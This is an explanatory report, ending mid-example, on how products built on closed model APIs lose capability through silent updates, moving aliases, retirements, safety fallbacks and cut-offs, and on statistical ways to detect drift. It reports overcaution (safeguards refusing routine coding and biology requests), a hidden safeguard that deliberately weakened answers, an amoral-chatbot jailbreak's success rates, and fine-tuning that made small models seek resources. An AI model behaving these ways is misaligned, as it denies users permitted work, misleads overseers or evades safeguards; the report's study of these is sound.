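# Revocability of capability built on closed model APIs

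## What the customer holds and what the provider holds

What a large language model can do depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking permission. Some developers publish the weights of their models for download, and these are called open-weight models. The developers of the strongest commercial models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly share the weights only with a few hosting partners, and these are called closed models. Customers use a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers.

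Coding assistants, customer-service agents and research tools now run on closed model APIs. The builder, meaning the company or person who makes such a product, may have written a great deal of software, but the model that produces the answers runs on the provider's computers. The provider can change or retire the model, make it refuse certain requests, or stop serving the builder, and a government can order the provider to do so. A capability is revocable when another party can take it away from its user without the user's consent. How revocable a product is depends on which of its parts the builder holds.

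### One request, there and back

Suppose a small company sells a coding assistant that runs on a closed model, and a programmer asks it to fix a failing test in the billing code. The company's own program, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, first gathers the failing test, the files that look relevant, notes from earlier in the session, a list of tools (read a file, edit a file, run the tests) and a page or two of standing instructions. It combines these with the programmer's request into one long text and sends it to the API, along with the name of a model and a key that identifies the paying customer. The company holds everything up to this point and can read it, copy it and switch it to a different provider.

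The provider holds the rest, starting with what the model name refers to. The name may be a snapshot, which refers to one fixed version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for its flagship model, snapshots let a customer lock in a version so that its behaviour stays consistent. The name may instead be an alias, which the provider can point at successive versions. In OpenAI's *Changelog*, the alias "gpt-5.6" leads to the model GPT-5.6 Sol, while "chat-latest" follows whatever model ChatGPT currently runs. OpenAI moved "chat-latest" three times between June and October 2026.

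Customers cannot always tell from a model name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Under Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine expose some form of versioned name, but only five document a name that customers can pin, and only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

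A router then sends the request to a group of machines. Anthropic runs its Claude models on three families of chips and has set up some servers for unusually long inputs. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how, in August 2025, a fault sent some ordinary requests to those long-input servers. The answers to those requests got worse, though customers had asked for the same model as before.

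The text that reaches the model usually begins with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions. The coding-assistant company wrote one as part of its scaffold. A provider can also add its own instructions, which customers cannot inspect.

Safety classifiers, smaller automated systems that inspect requests or answers, can stop the exchange at this stage. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that they may act before the model has written anything or partway through an answer. In either case, the customer's software receives a normal response marked as a refusal, and the builder can set up a fallback that sends the same request to another model. Because classifiers are separate from the model, a provider can add them to one model and not another. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* lists them for Fable 5 but not for Mythos 5.

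The last component is the inference software, which loads the weights, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one and repeats the process. Its settings can also affect the answers, for example when a host stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Abraham and Bucknall point to an open-weight OpenAI model that the hosting company Together AI serves at a published precision and its competitor Groq serves at an undisclosed one.

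The answer might be an instruction to change one line and run the tests. The scaffold does this and sends the result back as a new request. One repair can take many such rounds, and each one passes through all the provider's layers again. Every response includes a model name, but the customer has to trust the provider that it is accurate. None of the nine providers gives outsiders a way to check that the system behind the name is the one in the published safety evaluation.

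A pinned snapshot therefore guarantees less than it seems to. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but the router, the classifiers and the logic for picking tokens can all change. If a previously stable ID starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update, according to Anthropic's documentation. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that developers using an ordinary code library choose a version, test it and adopt it deliberately. By contrast, a hosted model can change with no new version to adopt, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou found when they compared ChatGPT's answers a few months apart in 2023.

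The division between what the customer holds and what the provider holds also changes, and lately providers have come to hold more. OpenAI offers web search, file search, a code interpreter and a command line as hosted tools for GPT-6 Astra, all of which a builder could run instead. In September 2026 it opened a public beta of its Agents API, in which OpenAI also supplies the harness, running the session, compressing the history when it grows too long and recovering from failures. A builder who uses it writes less code but holds less of the system. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had shut down the Assistants API, an older interface for building agents, and told its users to migrate. They lost part of their scaffold even though the models stayed available.

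### What a scaffold adds, and to whom it belongs

If scaffolds were mere plumbing, it would hardly matter who held them. The usual reference for the view that they are much more is a survey from December 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected techniques that improve a model after its main training run and sorted them into five groups:

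- tool use, such as teaching a model to work with a web browser or a calculator;
- prompting, which changes only the text that goes in;
- scaffolding, in the narrower sense of programs that structure the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it;
- solution choice, which generates many answers and selects one;
- data, meaning better material for fine-tuning, a short extra round of training.

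Gains on different tests are hard to compare, so the survey converts them into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a score of *p\** with the technique, *C′* is the estimated training compute that a model of the same family would need to reach *p\** without it. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*. A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much on that test as five times the training compute would have.

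Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning step by step. On two sets of mathematical word problems, it raised the score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM by more than switching to the 540-billion version did. The two versions trained on the same amount of text, so the gain was equivalent to roughly 9 times the training compute (540/62). A scaffold called LATS has the model attempt a programming problem along several branches, test the code and reflect on what failed. With LATS, the older GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on a standard coding test. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times GPT-3.5's, so this gain was equivalent to more than 10 times the training compute.

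Most of the techniques in the survey came out above 5 and many above 20. Fine-tuning, where a technique needed it, typically used under 1% of the original training compute, and prompts and scaffolds needed no training at all. Training GPT-4 took an estimated $50 million of compute, so very few organisations could advance the frontier by training, but almost anyone with API access could write a better scaffold. These figures leave out human labour and the builder's running costs. LATS makes about 80 times as many model calls as a single attempt (five candidates at each of up to eight steps, with two calls per candidate), and the provider bills for all of them.

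The individual numbers are uncertain, as Davidson and colleagues say. They ran no experiments and took their scores from papers whose authors had some reason to pick tests that made their methods look good. PaLM's largest version had too little training for its size, which inflates the figure of 9, and the same calculation on newer models gave smaller gains. All the examples date from 2023 or earlier. For agents the measure often doesn't work, because a language model alone cannot operate laboratory equipment or play Minecraft, and no amount of extra training compute would let it match the scaffolded version. The survey includes a system that synthesised several chemicals, which it could do only by combining several instances of GPT-4 with web search and a liquid-handling robot.

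This is why it is unclear who owns the gain. The builder can argue that the model alone would not have done the job and that the code that made the difference is on the builder's own disk. But that code does nothing without a model, and how much it adds depends on the model. Davidson and colleagues note that larger models often benefit more. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, helped large models most, and small versions of one tool-using system struggled to learn its tools. A builder who has to move a scaffold to a weaker model may therefore lose some of the scaffold's gain on top of the difference between the models. To find out how much is left, the builder has to swap the model and rerun the tests.

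Not all five groups of techniques leave the builder with something to keep. Prompts, scaffolds and selection code are files that the builder holds. Fine-tuning a closed model produces new weights, but these stay with the provider. Providers also don't offer fine-tuning for every closed model; OpenAI lists it as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra.

Even the files can stop working when the provider changes its rules. On GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI does not accept custom values for temperature, the setting that controls how much answers vary. Techniques that generate many candidates and choose among them have often relied on that setting. On several of its newer models, Anthropic may refuse a prompt that asks the model to write its reasoning in a scratchpad section of the answer, which is close to what a chain-of-thought prompt did in 2022. The providers' newer models reason internally before they answer,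 so much of the gain from such prompts now comes from the model itself, which the provider holds.

### Five ways to lose it

A provider that revokes API access can block future requests, but it cannot take back the code a model has already written for a customer, or the customer's scaffold, test suites and logs. Downloaded weights cannot be taken back either, which is why proposals for governing dangerous models have treated API access as the cautious option. Davidson and colleagues describe API access as something a developer can reverse, unlike a release of the weights.

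Withdrawal takes five forms, and each acts at a different point on the route that the request took.

| Form of withdrawal | Notice | Visibility | Reach | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent change | None | Low | Some or all | Rollback |
| Retirement | Usually months | High | All customers | Rarely any |
| Refusal or fallback | None | Varies | Flagged requests | Retry |
| Cut-off by provider | Varies | High | Chosen customers | Agreement |
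| Cut-off by government order | Varies | High | Those covered | New order |

A silent change can happen at any layer on the provider's side. Abraham and Bucknall define it as a change in behaviour, or in the system, that no public notice ties to a named version and a date. Such changes affect users unevenly because requests are routed unevenly. In the 2025 fault at Anthropic, some users had trouble while others noticed nothing. When a provider retires a model, requests that name it fail from a date the provider has usually published in advance. The date depends on the host, so Amazon's cloud still listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own API.

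The classifiers trigger refusals and fallbacks on single requests, so a product can keep running while one part of its work stops. The provider decides how visible these are to the customer. Anthropic marks a refusal in the response and names the model that took over after a fallback. Swapping in a weaker model without telling the customer would be a silent change.

A cut-off applies to the customer's account and leaves the model available to others. In July 2025, Anthropic revoked the API access of OpenAI, a direct competitor, and continued to serve everyone else. A cut-off required by a government order can look the same to the customer. But while a provider can reverse its own decision, it cannot lawfully restore access under an order until the government lifts the order or a court strikes it down.

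## Behaviour that changes under the same model name

When the behaviour behind a model name changes, requests still succeed but the answers differ, so a builder can easily spend a week looking for a fault in their own code. An account closure is easier to notice because the customer's next request fails. Researchers use "drift" to mean a measured difference over time in how a service answers the same requests. Much of the discussion goes back to a 2023 experiment and an argument about what it showed.

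### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI offered all four snapshots through its API. The researchers sent each one the same prompts, with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1, which keeps answers nearly the same from one run to the next. They revised the paper later in 2023, and the *Harvard Data Science Review* published it in 2024.

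The study used eight tasks whose answers are fairly easy to score. The main measure was accuracy for two kinds of mathematical problem and for questions from the US medical licensing exam. For sensitive questions and an opinion survey, it was the response rate, the share of questions that the model answered directly. A program counted as correct if it ran and passed its tests without any edits to the model's output. For visual puzzles and for an agent that looks things up in Wikipedia, the model's answer had to match the right answer exactly.

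On every task, the researchers also recorded verbosity (response length in characters) and mismatch (how often the two versions of a model gave different final answers to the same prompt). Mismatch reveals changes that average accuracy can hide. GPT-4's accuracy on the medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

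The table gives the results on mathematics, sensitive questions and code, in percentages.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite: correct | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting happy numbers: correct | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions: answered | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Code: passes as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
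| Code: passes once extra text is removed | 52.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

The prime-number task had 1,000 questions, half about primes and half about composite numbers, and the prompt asked the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. In June GPT-4 called almost every number composite, which is right half the time. Its average response shrank from 638 characters in March to 4. GPT-3.5's score improved because in March it had tended to write "No" first and then reason its way to "this is a prime number", and the scoring counted the "No".

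A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. When given 500 questions, each about how many happy numbers lie in a short interval, the June version of GPT-4 mostly answered that there was one.

Some of the changes look deliberate, and some customers would have welcomed them. The models should not have answered the 100 sensitive questions directly, so the fall in GPT-4's rate of direct answers from 21% to 5% is an improvement. GPT-4 also became more resistant to a popular jailbreak prompt that casts the model as an amoral chatbot. With that prompt, it answered 78% of the questions directly in March and 31% in June. On 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, because the June version often replied that it had no personal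 opinions. A company that used the model to simulate survey respondents would have lost most of its responses.

The code result most resembles an ordinary software failure. The researchers submitted answers to 50 easy exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site, directly to the site's automatic judge. The June versions put formatting marks around the program, probably so that a chat window would display it as code, and the marks made it invalid. With the marks removed, GPT-4 solved more exercises in June than in March.

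GPT-4's score with the Wikipedia agent went the other way, rising from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June, while GPT-3.5's fell by almost 9 points. The agent came from LangChain, a popular library for building on language models, and its prompt told the model to write each step in a fixed format. In one example from March, GPT-4 found the right answer but wrote it in another form, and LangChain's software returned an error because it could not read the output. Greater knowledge would not plausibly explain so large a gain in three months.

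Only the opinion survey has a direct check on how much of the drift was chance. GPT-3.5 gave a different opinion on 27% of questions in June than in March, whereas two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% of questions (March) or 7.0% (June), so the change was well above the noise. The other tasks have no such baseline. It's hard to see how chance could produce the drops in the table, but it could easily explain the two-point gains on visual puzzles. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, observes that none of the studies of drift in deployed models, including this one, reports how small a change it could have detected.

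### A prompt that stopped working

Chen and colleagues also ran both mathematical tasks with a plain prompt that asked only for the answer. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is the difference between the scores with the step-by-step prompt and the plain prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting is one of the low-compute techniques that Davidson and colleagues estimated to improve a model as much as training it with several times the compute. Scores are again percentages correct, and gains are in percentage points.

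| Prompt | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes, plain | 59.6 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Primes, step by step | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Gain | +24.4 | +0.1 | −0.9 | +15.8 |
| Happy numbers, plain | 27.0 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 27.6 |
| Happy numbers, step by step | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Gain | +56.6 | +3.2 | −1.6 | +20.6 |

In March, asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its score on primes by 24.4 points, but in June the same prompt gave no gain. Its score with the plain prompt also fell, by 8.6 points, though most of the 32.9-point drop in its step-by-step score came from losing that gain. On happy numbers, the plain prompt did slightly better in June than in March, so the whole loss came from the change in what the step-by-step prompt added.

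A step-by-step prompt helps because the model writes out intermediate results and can then use them. The June version of GPT-4 ignored the instruction and wrote only the answer, as the response lengths show. On the happy-number task it wrote about 10 characters, whereas the March version had written over 2,000.

A builder who tested the prompt on GPT-4 in March would have had good reason to think of the 24 points as their own work, because the prompt was a file on their disk that nobody had changed. A builder who tested it on GPT-3.5 in March would have found that it did nothing and, if they had then deleted it, would have missed a gain of 16 to 21 points in June. Most scaffolds contain dozens of choices like this one, each tuned to how the model behaved at the time.

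Chen and colleagues suspected a common cause, that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general. They asked for an answer in square brackets on 200 paper abstracts, and GPT-4 complied in 99.5% of cases in March and 0.5% in June. The June version did use the brackets, but it capitalised the answer. Compliance with an instruction not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in reply to sensitive questions fell from 74% to 19%. Compliance with simple formatting instructions barely changed when they were given one at a time, but it changed more for some pairs. GPT-4's score for removing quotation marks and adding a comma after each word fell by 24 points. These tests are strict, and the drop in the square-bracket test would have been far smaller with a scorer that ignored capital letters, but software that reads a model's output is often just as strict.

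### Capability and behaviour

The first, shorter version of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* appeared in July 2023 and covered four tasks. Its most quoted finding was that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many users already believed that OpenAI had secretly made GPT-4 worse to save money, which OpenAI denied, and some headlines presented the paper as proof. James Zou, one of the paper's authors, was more careful, telling Scientific American for its article *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving or declining.

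Within weeks, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton published an objection to the paper. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) separates what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive main training run, which a developer does not repeat for a given model. Its behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, which is cheap and which developers do regularly. Fine-tuning can bring out a capability or suppress it. So a model's capabilities should stay about the same over a few months while its behaviour changes a lot, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought the paper's results fitted this exactly.

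Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the paper had marked code wrong for its formatting without checking whether the code worked. They also pointed out that every number in the mathematics test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. When they gave the same models 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. In most cases neither version tested the divisors. The March version would list every prime it needed to check and then state, without doing any division, that none of them was a divisor. By their account, GPT-4 had never been able to test primes, and fine-tuning had only changed which answer it usually gave.

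The revised paper addressed both complaints by adding 500 composite numbers, which changed the headline figures to 84.0% and 51.1%, and by scoring the code again with the extra text removed. It also added the happy-number task, the medical exam, the opinion survey and the agent.

A high score on the revised prime test still doesn't show that a model can identify primes. About 67% of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. Someone who called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84%, which is what GPT-4 scored in March. The match could be a coincidence, and Chen and colleagues found the reasoning mostly sound in the eight March responses they read. But their examples show the model correctly ruling out 16,450 and 9,175 as primes by their last digits and then wrongly stating that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. In Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier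 test, which left out every composite with a factor below 30, the March version called nearly all the composites prime. Both sets of results fit a model that checks the last digit and otherwise guesses "prime".

The happy-number result is harder to explain away, because no obvious rule of thumb gets 83.6% of those counts exactly right. The March version was probably doing the arithmetic when the prompt told it to write out its steps. The main objection still stands, though, because the revised paper did not look for a different prompt that would have made the June version write out its steps again. Narayanan and Kapoor thought such a prompt probably existed. Their October 2023 lecture slides keep the verdict of "no evidence of capability degradation" and add that slightly different prompts would bring out the capability.

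Later experiments support the idea that fine-tuning for one purpose can change other behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. The harmful advice also made the models more inclined to seek resources for themselves and to comply with harmful requests, though the training covered neither. One of the models can reason at length before it answers. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, but with reasoning on they hardly changed until the share reached 90%. Two customers of the same updated model could therefore see different amounts of drift if they ran it at different settings. Kaplan induced the drift on purpose, in models far smaller than the commercial ones, so the experiment shows that such side effects are possible but gives little evidence of how often providers cause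 them.

The distinction between capability and behaviour matters less to someone whose product has broken than it does to science. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, it is little comfort to a user to hear that the capability is still there but now needs a different prompt. The distinction does affect what the builder should do next. A builder who has lost a capability needs another model, but if only the behaviour has changed, a few days of work on the prompts or on the code that reads the output may be enough, as removing the formatting marks was for the LeetCode exercises. Either way, the builder has to do the work whenever the provider decides to make such a change.

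The study also provides no evidence that either version changed after its release. Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI was offering side by side. A customer whose software requested the March snapshot would have seen none of these changes in June, while one who used an undated name would have seen all of them as soon as OpenAI moved that name to the June version. Pinning a snapshot only postponed the problem, though, because OpenAI at the time kept each one available for just a few months.

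### Names that move

An alias is the simplest way for behaviour to change under a fixed name, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek provides the clearest record of one. Customers have been able to request "deepseek-chat" since May 2024. According to DeepSeek's release notes, which Abraham and Bucknall reviewed, the model behind that name changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek said it was keeping the name for backward compatibility, and software that used it kept working in the sense that requests still got answers.

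Other companies also change which model a name refers to. According to Google's cloud documentation, the auto-updated alias of a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version, and the hosting company Groq automatically moves requests for some older Llama models to newer variants. These changes are public, so a builder who reads the release notes will know that something changed and when, but not which of their prompts it affected.

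The newest evidence on a moving alias comes from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether chatbots encourage delusional thinking. An open-weight model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user interested in conspiracy theories, strange signs or half-formed scientific ideas in 20-turn conversations. Graders then marked each chatbot reply for four kinds of good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help, and four kinds of bad behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true.

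In early October 2025 the researchers ran 14 such conversations with ChatGPT-5 through the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest". They compared these with conversations from an earlier benchmark, which had started from the same 14 prompts and used the same API name in mid-August, soon after the model's release. Bad behaviour outweighed good by roughly ten to one in August, but by October good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar factor.

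A dated snapshot of GPT-5 graded both sets, so the grader did not change. GPT-4o, an older model, gave about the same results on both dates, which makes it less likely that a difference in procedure caused the reversal. The size of the effect is less certain. Human graders also scored the October conversations, and by their scores good behaviour led by about 2.6 to 1. The sample was also small, at fourteen conversations.

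The comparison by Kirgis and colleagues shows that a published test result for a name like "gpt-5-chat-latest" can be badly out of date within two months, though in this case the later version was safer. OpenAI describes the name as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so customers who choose it have chosen a model that can change. For that reason, the comparison is too weak to support their conclusion that safety testing is "practically for naught" when the system can differ so much from one test to the next. It also doesn't establish whether OpenAI replaced the snapshot, changed a system prompt or added a filter.

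A provider can also return a model to an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users found that it now flattered them excessively. OpenAI withdrew the update within about a week.

### Instructions and settings around the model

Behaviour can change a great deal while the weights stay the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o through the API and in the ChatGPT application, under names that OpenAI presents as equivalent. The API version showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour per turn, and the application version suggested outside help about 40 times as often. Possible reasons include differences in system prompts, tools, safety filters and numerical precision. The same model can also behave differently depending on the provider, since Microsoft's cloud service applies content filtering to OpenAI's GPT-5 models by default and OpenAI's own API does not.

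Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of such changes in April 2026, after six weeks of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code. Three separate decisions or faults were involved.

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. The Decoder (2026) reported that internal tests had shown only slightly worse results at the lower setting. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
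- On 26 March a faulty update caused the model to keep discarding its earlier reasoning in the middle of a session, so that it appeared forgetful, as LeadDev (2026) put it, and used up customers' allowances faster. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April a new line in the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between uses of its tools. The quality of its code fell, and Anthropic removed the line four days later.

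Each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic (2026) reported that the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and that at first neither its staff's use of the tool nor its internal tests reproduced the problem. The model names shown to users never changed.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the weights and the API were unaffected. A builder who called the same Claude models through the API with their own harness would therefore have noticed nothing. Only people who used Anthropic's harness lost six weeks of reliable service. This is some of the better evidence that keeping one's own harness is worth the trouble, even when someone else owns the model.

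### Faults in the software that runs the model

Providers also change behaviour by accident. In August and September 2025, Anthropic had three overlapping faults, one of which sent some ordinary requests to its long-input servers. This misrouting began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it much worse, and at the peak, during one hour on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the router tends to send a user's follow-up requests to the same group of machines. On Amazon's cloud the same fault peaked at 0.18% of requests, so two customers with identical software could have been affected very differently.

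A second fault began on 25 August, when a misconfigured server occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who asked a question in English got Thai characters in the middle of the reply. It also affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote about it in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. He quoted Anthropic's status report, according to which the disruption to Opus 4.1 lasted 56.5 hours.

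The third fault changed the model's behaviour without changing its weights. To choose the next token, the software ranks the candidates by probability and keeps only those near the top. On Google's TPU chips, which serve some of Anthropic's traffic, the model computes the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler switches some later operations to 32 bits because the hardware runs those faster. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the best candidate was dropped.

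Anthropic had patched this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to remove the cause and took out the patch, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most likely next tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, depending on how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method and warned that some users might want to adjust their sampling settings, so the repair also changed the model's behaviour slightly.

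Anthropic's tests missed these faults for weeks, partly because the model often recovers from a single mistake and still finishes the task. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the faulty conversations. These episodes are well documented only because Anthropic chose to publish them. Its account cannot be used to estimate how many similar faults other providers have had, or how many nobody noticed.

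Many customers suspect that providers quietly swap in cheaper versions of a model when demand is high. One way to do this would be quantization, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI discloses the precision at which it serves its models. For closed models, the suspicion remains unproven. Narayanan and Kapoor found no support for it in the 2023 data, and Anthropic states that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Customers cannot check that statement, but the faults Anthropic admitted to in the same document would account for the complaints it was answering.

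### Fable 5 after its return

The most recent large wave of complaints concerned Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, suspended three days later after a government order, and restored on 1 July. Within days, some users reported that it had got worse, saying it now blocked basic biology questions and was more restricted on coding tasks.

*Fable’s Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports Anthropic's response to the complaints about coding. Anthropic had added safeguards against cyberattacks as part of its agreement with the government, and it acknowledged that some routine coding requests would now fall back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It promised to "better distinguish genuine misuse from legitimate requests" in the following weeks. The complaints were therefore partly right, since some users who asked for Fable 5 were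 getting answers from another model. That explanation doesn't require any change in Fable 5's weights.

The cause of the biology complaints is less clear. Fable 5 launched with safeguards against some biological questions, and Anthropic's reported answer was about coding. Users may have encountered a stricter filter in July, or the original one for the first time.

Users had some reason to be suspicious. When Fable 5 was released in June, less than a month before the new complaints began, a hidden safeguard deliberately weakened its answers to requests about building powerful AI models. After protests, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible and apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". Neither the complaints nor Anthropic's reply included a before-and-after test on a fixed set of prompts, so the size of any change in July is unknown.

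## How a customer can detect an unannounced change

A customer who suspects that a hosted model has changed needs two samples of its answers, one from before the suspected change and one from after. A difference between the samples proves little, because an unchanged model also answers the same prompt in different ways. The software usually picks tokens partly at random, and even with that randomness turned off, the probabilities it computes vary slightly with the other requests the server is processing.

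Statisticians treat detecting a change as a two-sample test. Let *P* be the distribution of answers that the service gave to a set of prompts last month, and *Q* the distribution it gives today. The null hypothesis is that *P* = *Q*. The customer measures the distance between a sample from *P* and a sample from *Q*, and works out how often an unchanged service would produce a distance at least that large. That frequency is the p-value, and a small p-value is evidence of a change. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a given kind of change.

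To detect a change in a closed model, a customer must have saved a sample of its answers before the change. Someone who starts collecting answers after complaints begin has no earlier answers to compare them with.

### Rerunning a benchmark

The most familiar method, and the most expensive, is to give the service the same test questions at intervals and compare the scores, as the 2023 ChatGPT study did with two snapshots. A project called DailyBench ran a standard set of tests on five models four times a day, but ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

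Many answers can also change while the average score stays fairly steady, as happened with GPT-4 on the medical exam in 2023. In a preliminary run of Kaplan's drift tests, the overall score across seven kinds of misbehaviour did not change, though two of the seven had clearly shifted.

### Comparing samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text of the answers directly, without scoring them. The method therefore works for tasks such as summarising, where no program can check which answers are right.

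They measured how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The distance between the samples, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines three averages of that count:

MMD = (average within *P*) + (average within *Q*) − 2 × (average between *P* and *Q*)

Suppose two of last month's answers to a prompt match on average at 20 of 50 positions, and two of today's answers also match at 20. If an old answer and a new one match at only 14, the distance between the two sets of answers is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be close to 20 and the distance close to zero.

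Gao and colleagues tested this on open-weight models that they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected ten answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models compressed to lower numerical precision or watermarked. It detected every swap to a different model except those between close relatives in Meta's Llama family, where power was about 75%.

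They then audited 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one host) at nine companies that sold access to Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints gave answers whose distribution differed from that of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity failed every test, and the output of its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5's did. The most expensive audit cost 93 cents. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine hosts, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses the connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

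This audit could use Meta's weights as its reference. A customer of a closed model can only compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. That comparison will reveal a change since the first sample, but not whether the service matched the provider's description at that point. A detected difference does not necessarily mean lower quality. On a coding test, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores.

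### Tracking log-probabilities

Some APIs can return log-probabilities, or logprobs, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model computed for the most likely next tokens. A single request then yields up to 20 precise numbers as well as a token, so a monitor can learn much more from each request. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use this in a five-step method.

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities that come back.
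2. Repeat this *N* times in each period. If a token appears in some responses but is missing from another, fill the gap with the lowest log-probability in that response, since the true value cannot be higher.
3. For each token *i*, average its log-probability over the *N* responses. Call the averages *a*ᵢ for the first period and *b*ᵢ for the second.
4. Compute the mean absolute difference over all *n* tokens: *S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.
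5. Pool the 2*N* responses, split them at random into two groups of *N*, and compute *S* again for the new groups. After *B* such splits, *p* = (number of splits with a value at least as large as *S*) / *B*.

The last step is a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the labels "last month" and "today" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often produce a difference as large as the one observed.

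Here is an invented example with three responses from each period and two tokens, A and B.

| Response | Last month, A | Last month, B | Today, A | Today, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.16 | −0.63 | −0.96 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −1.24 | −0.57 | −1.04 |
| Average | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

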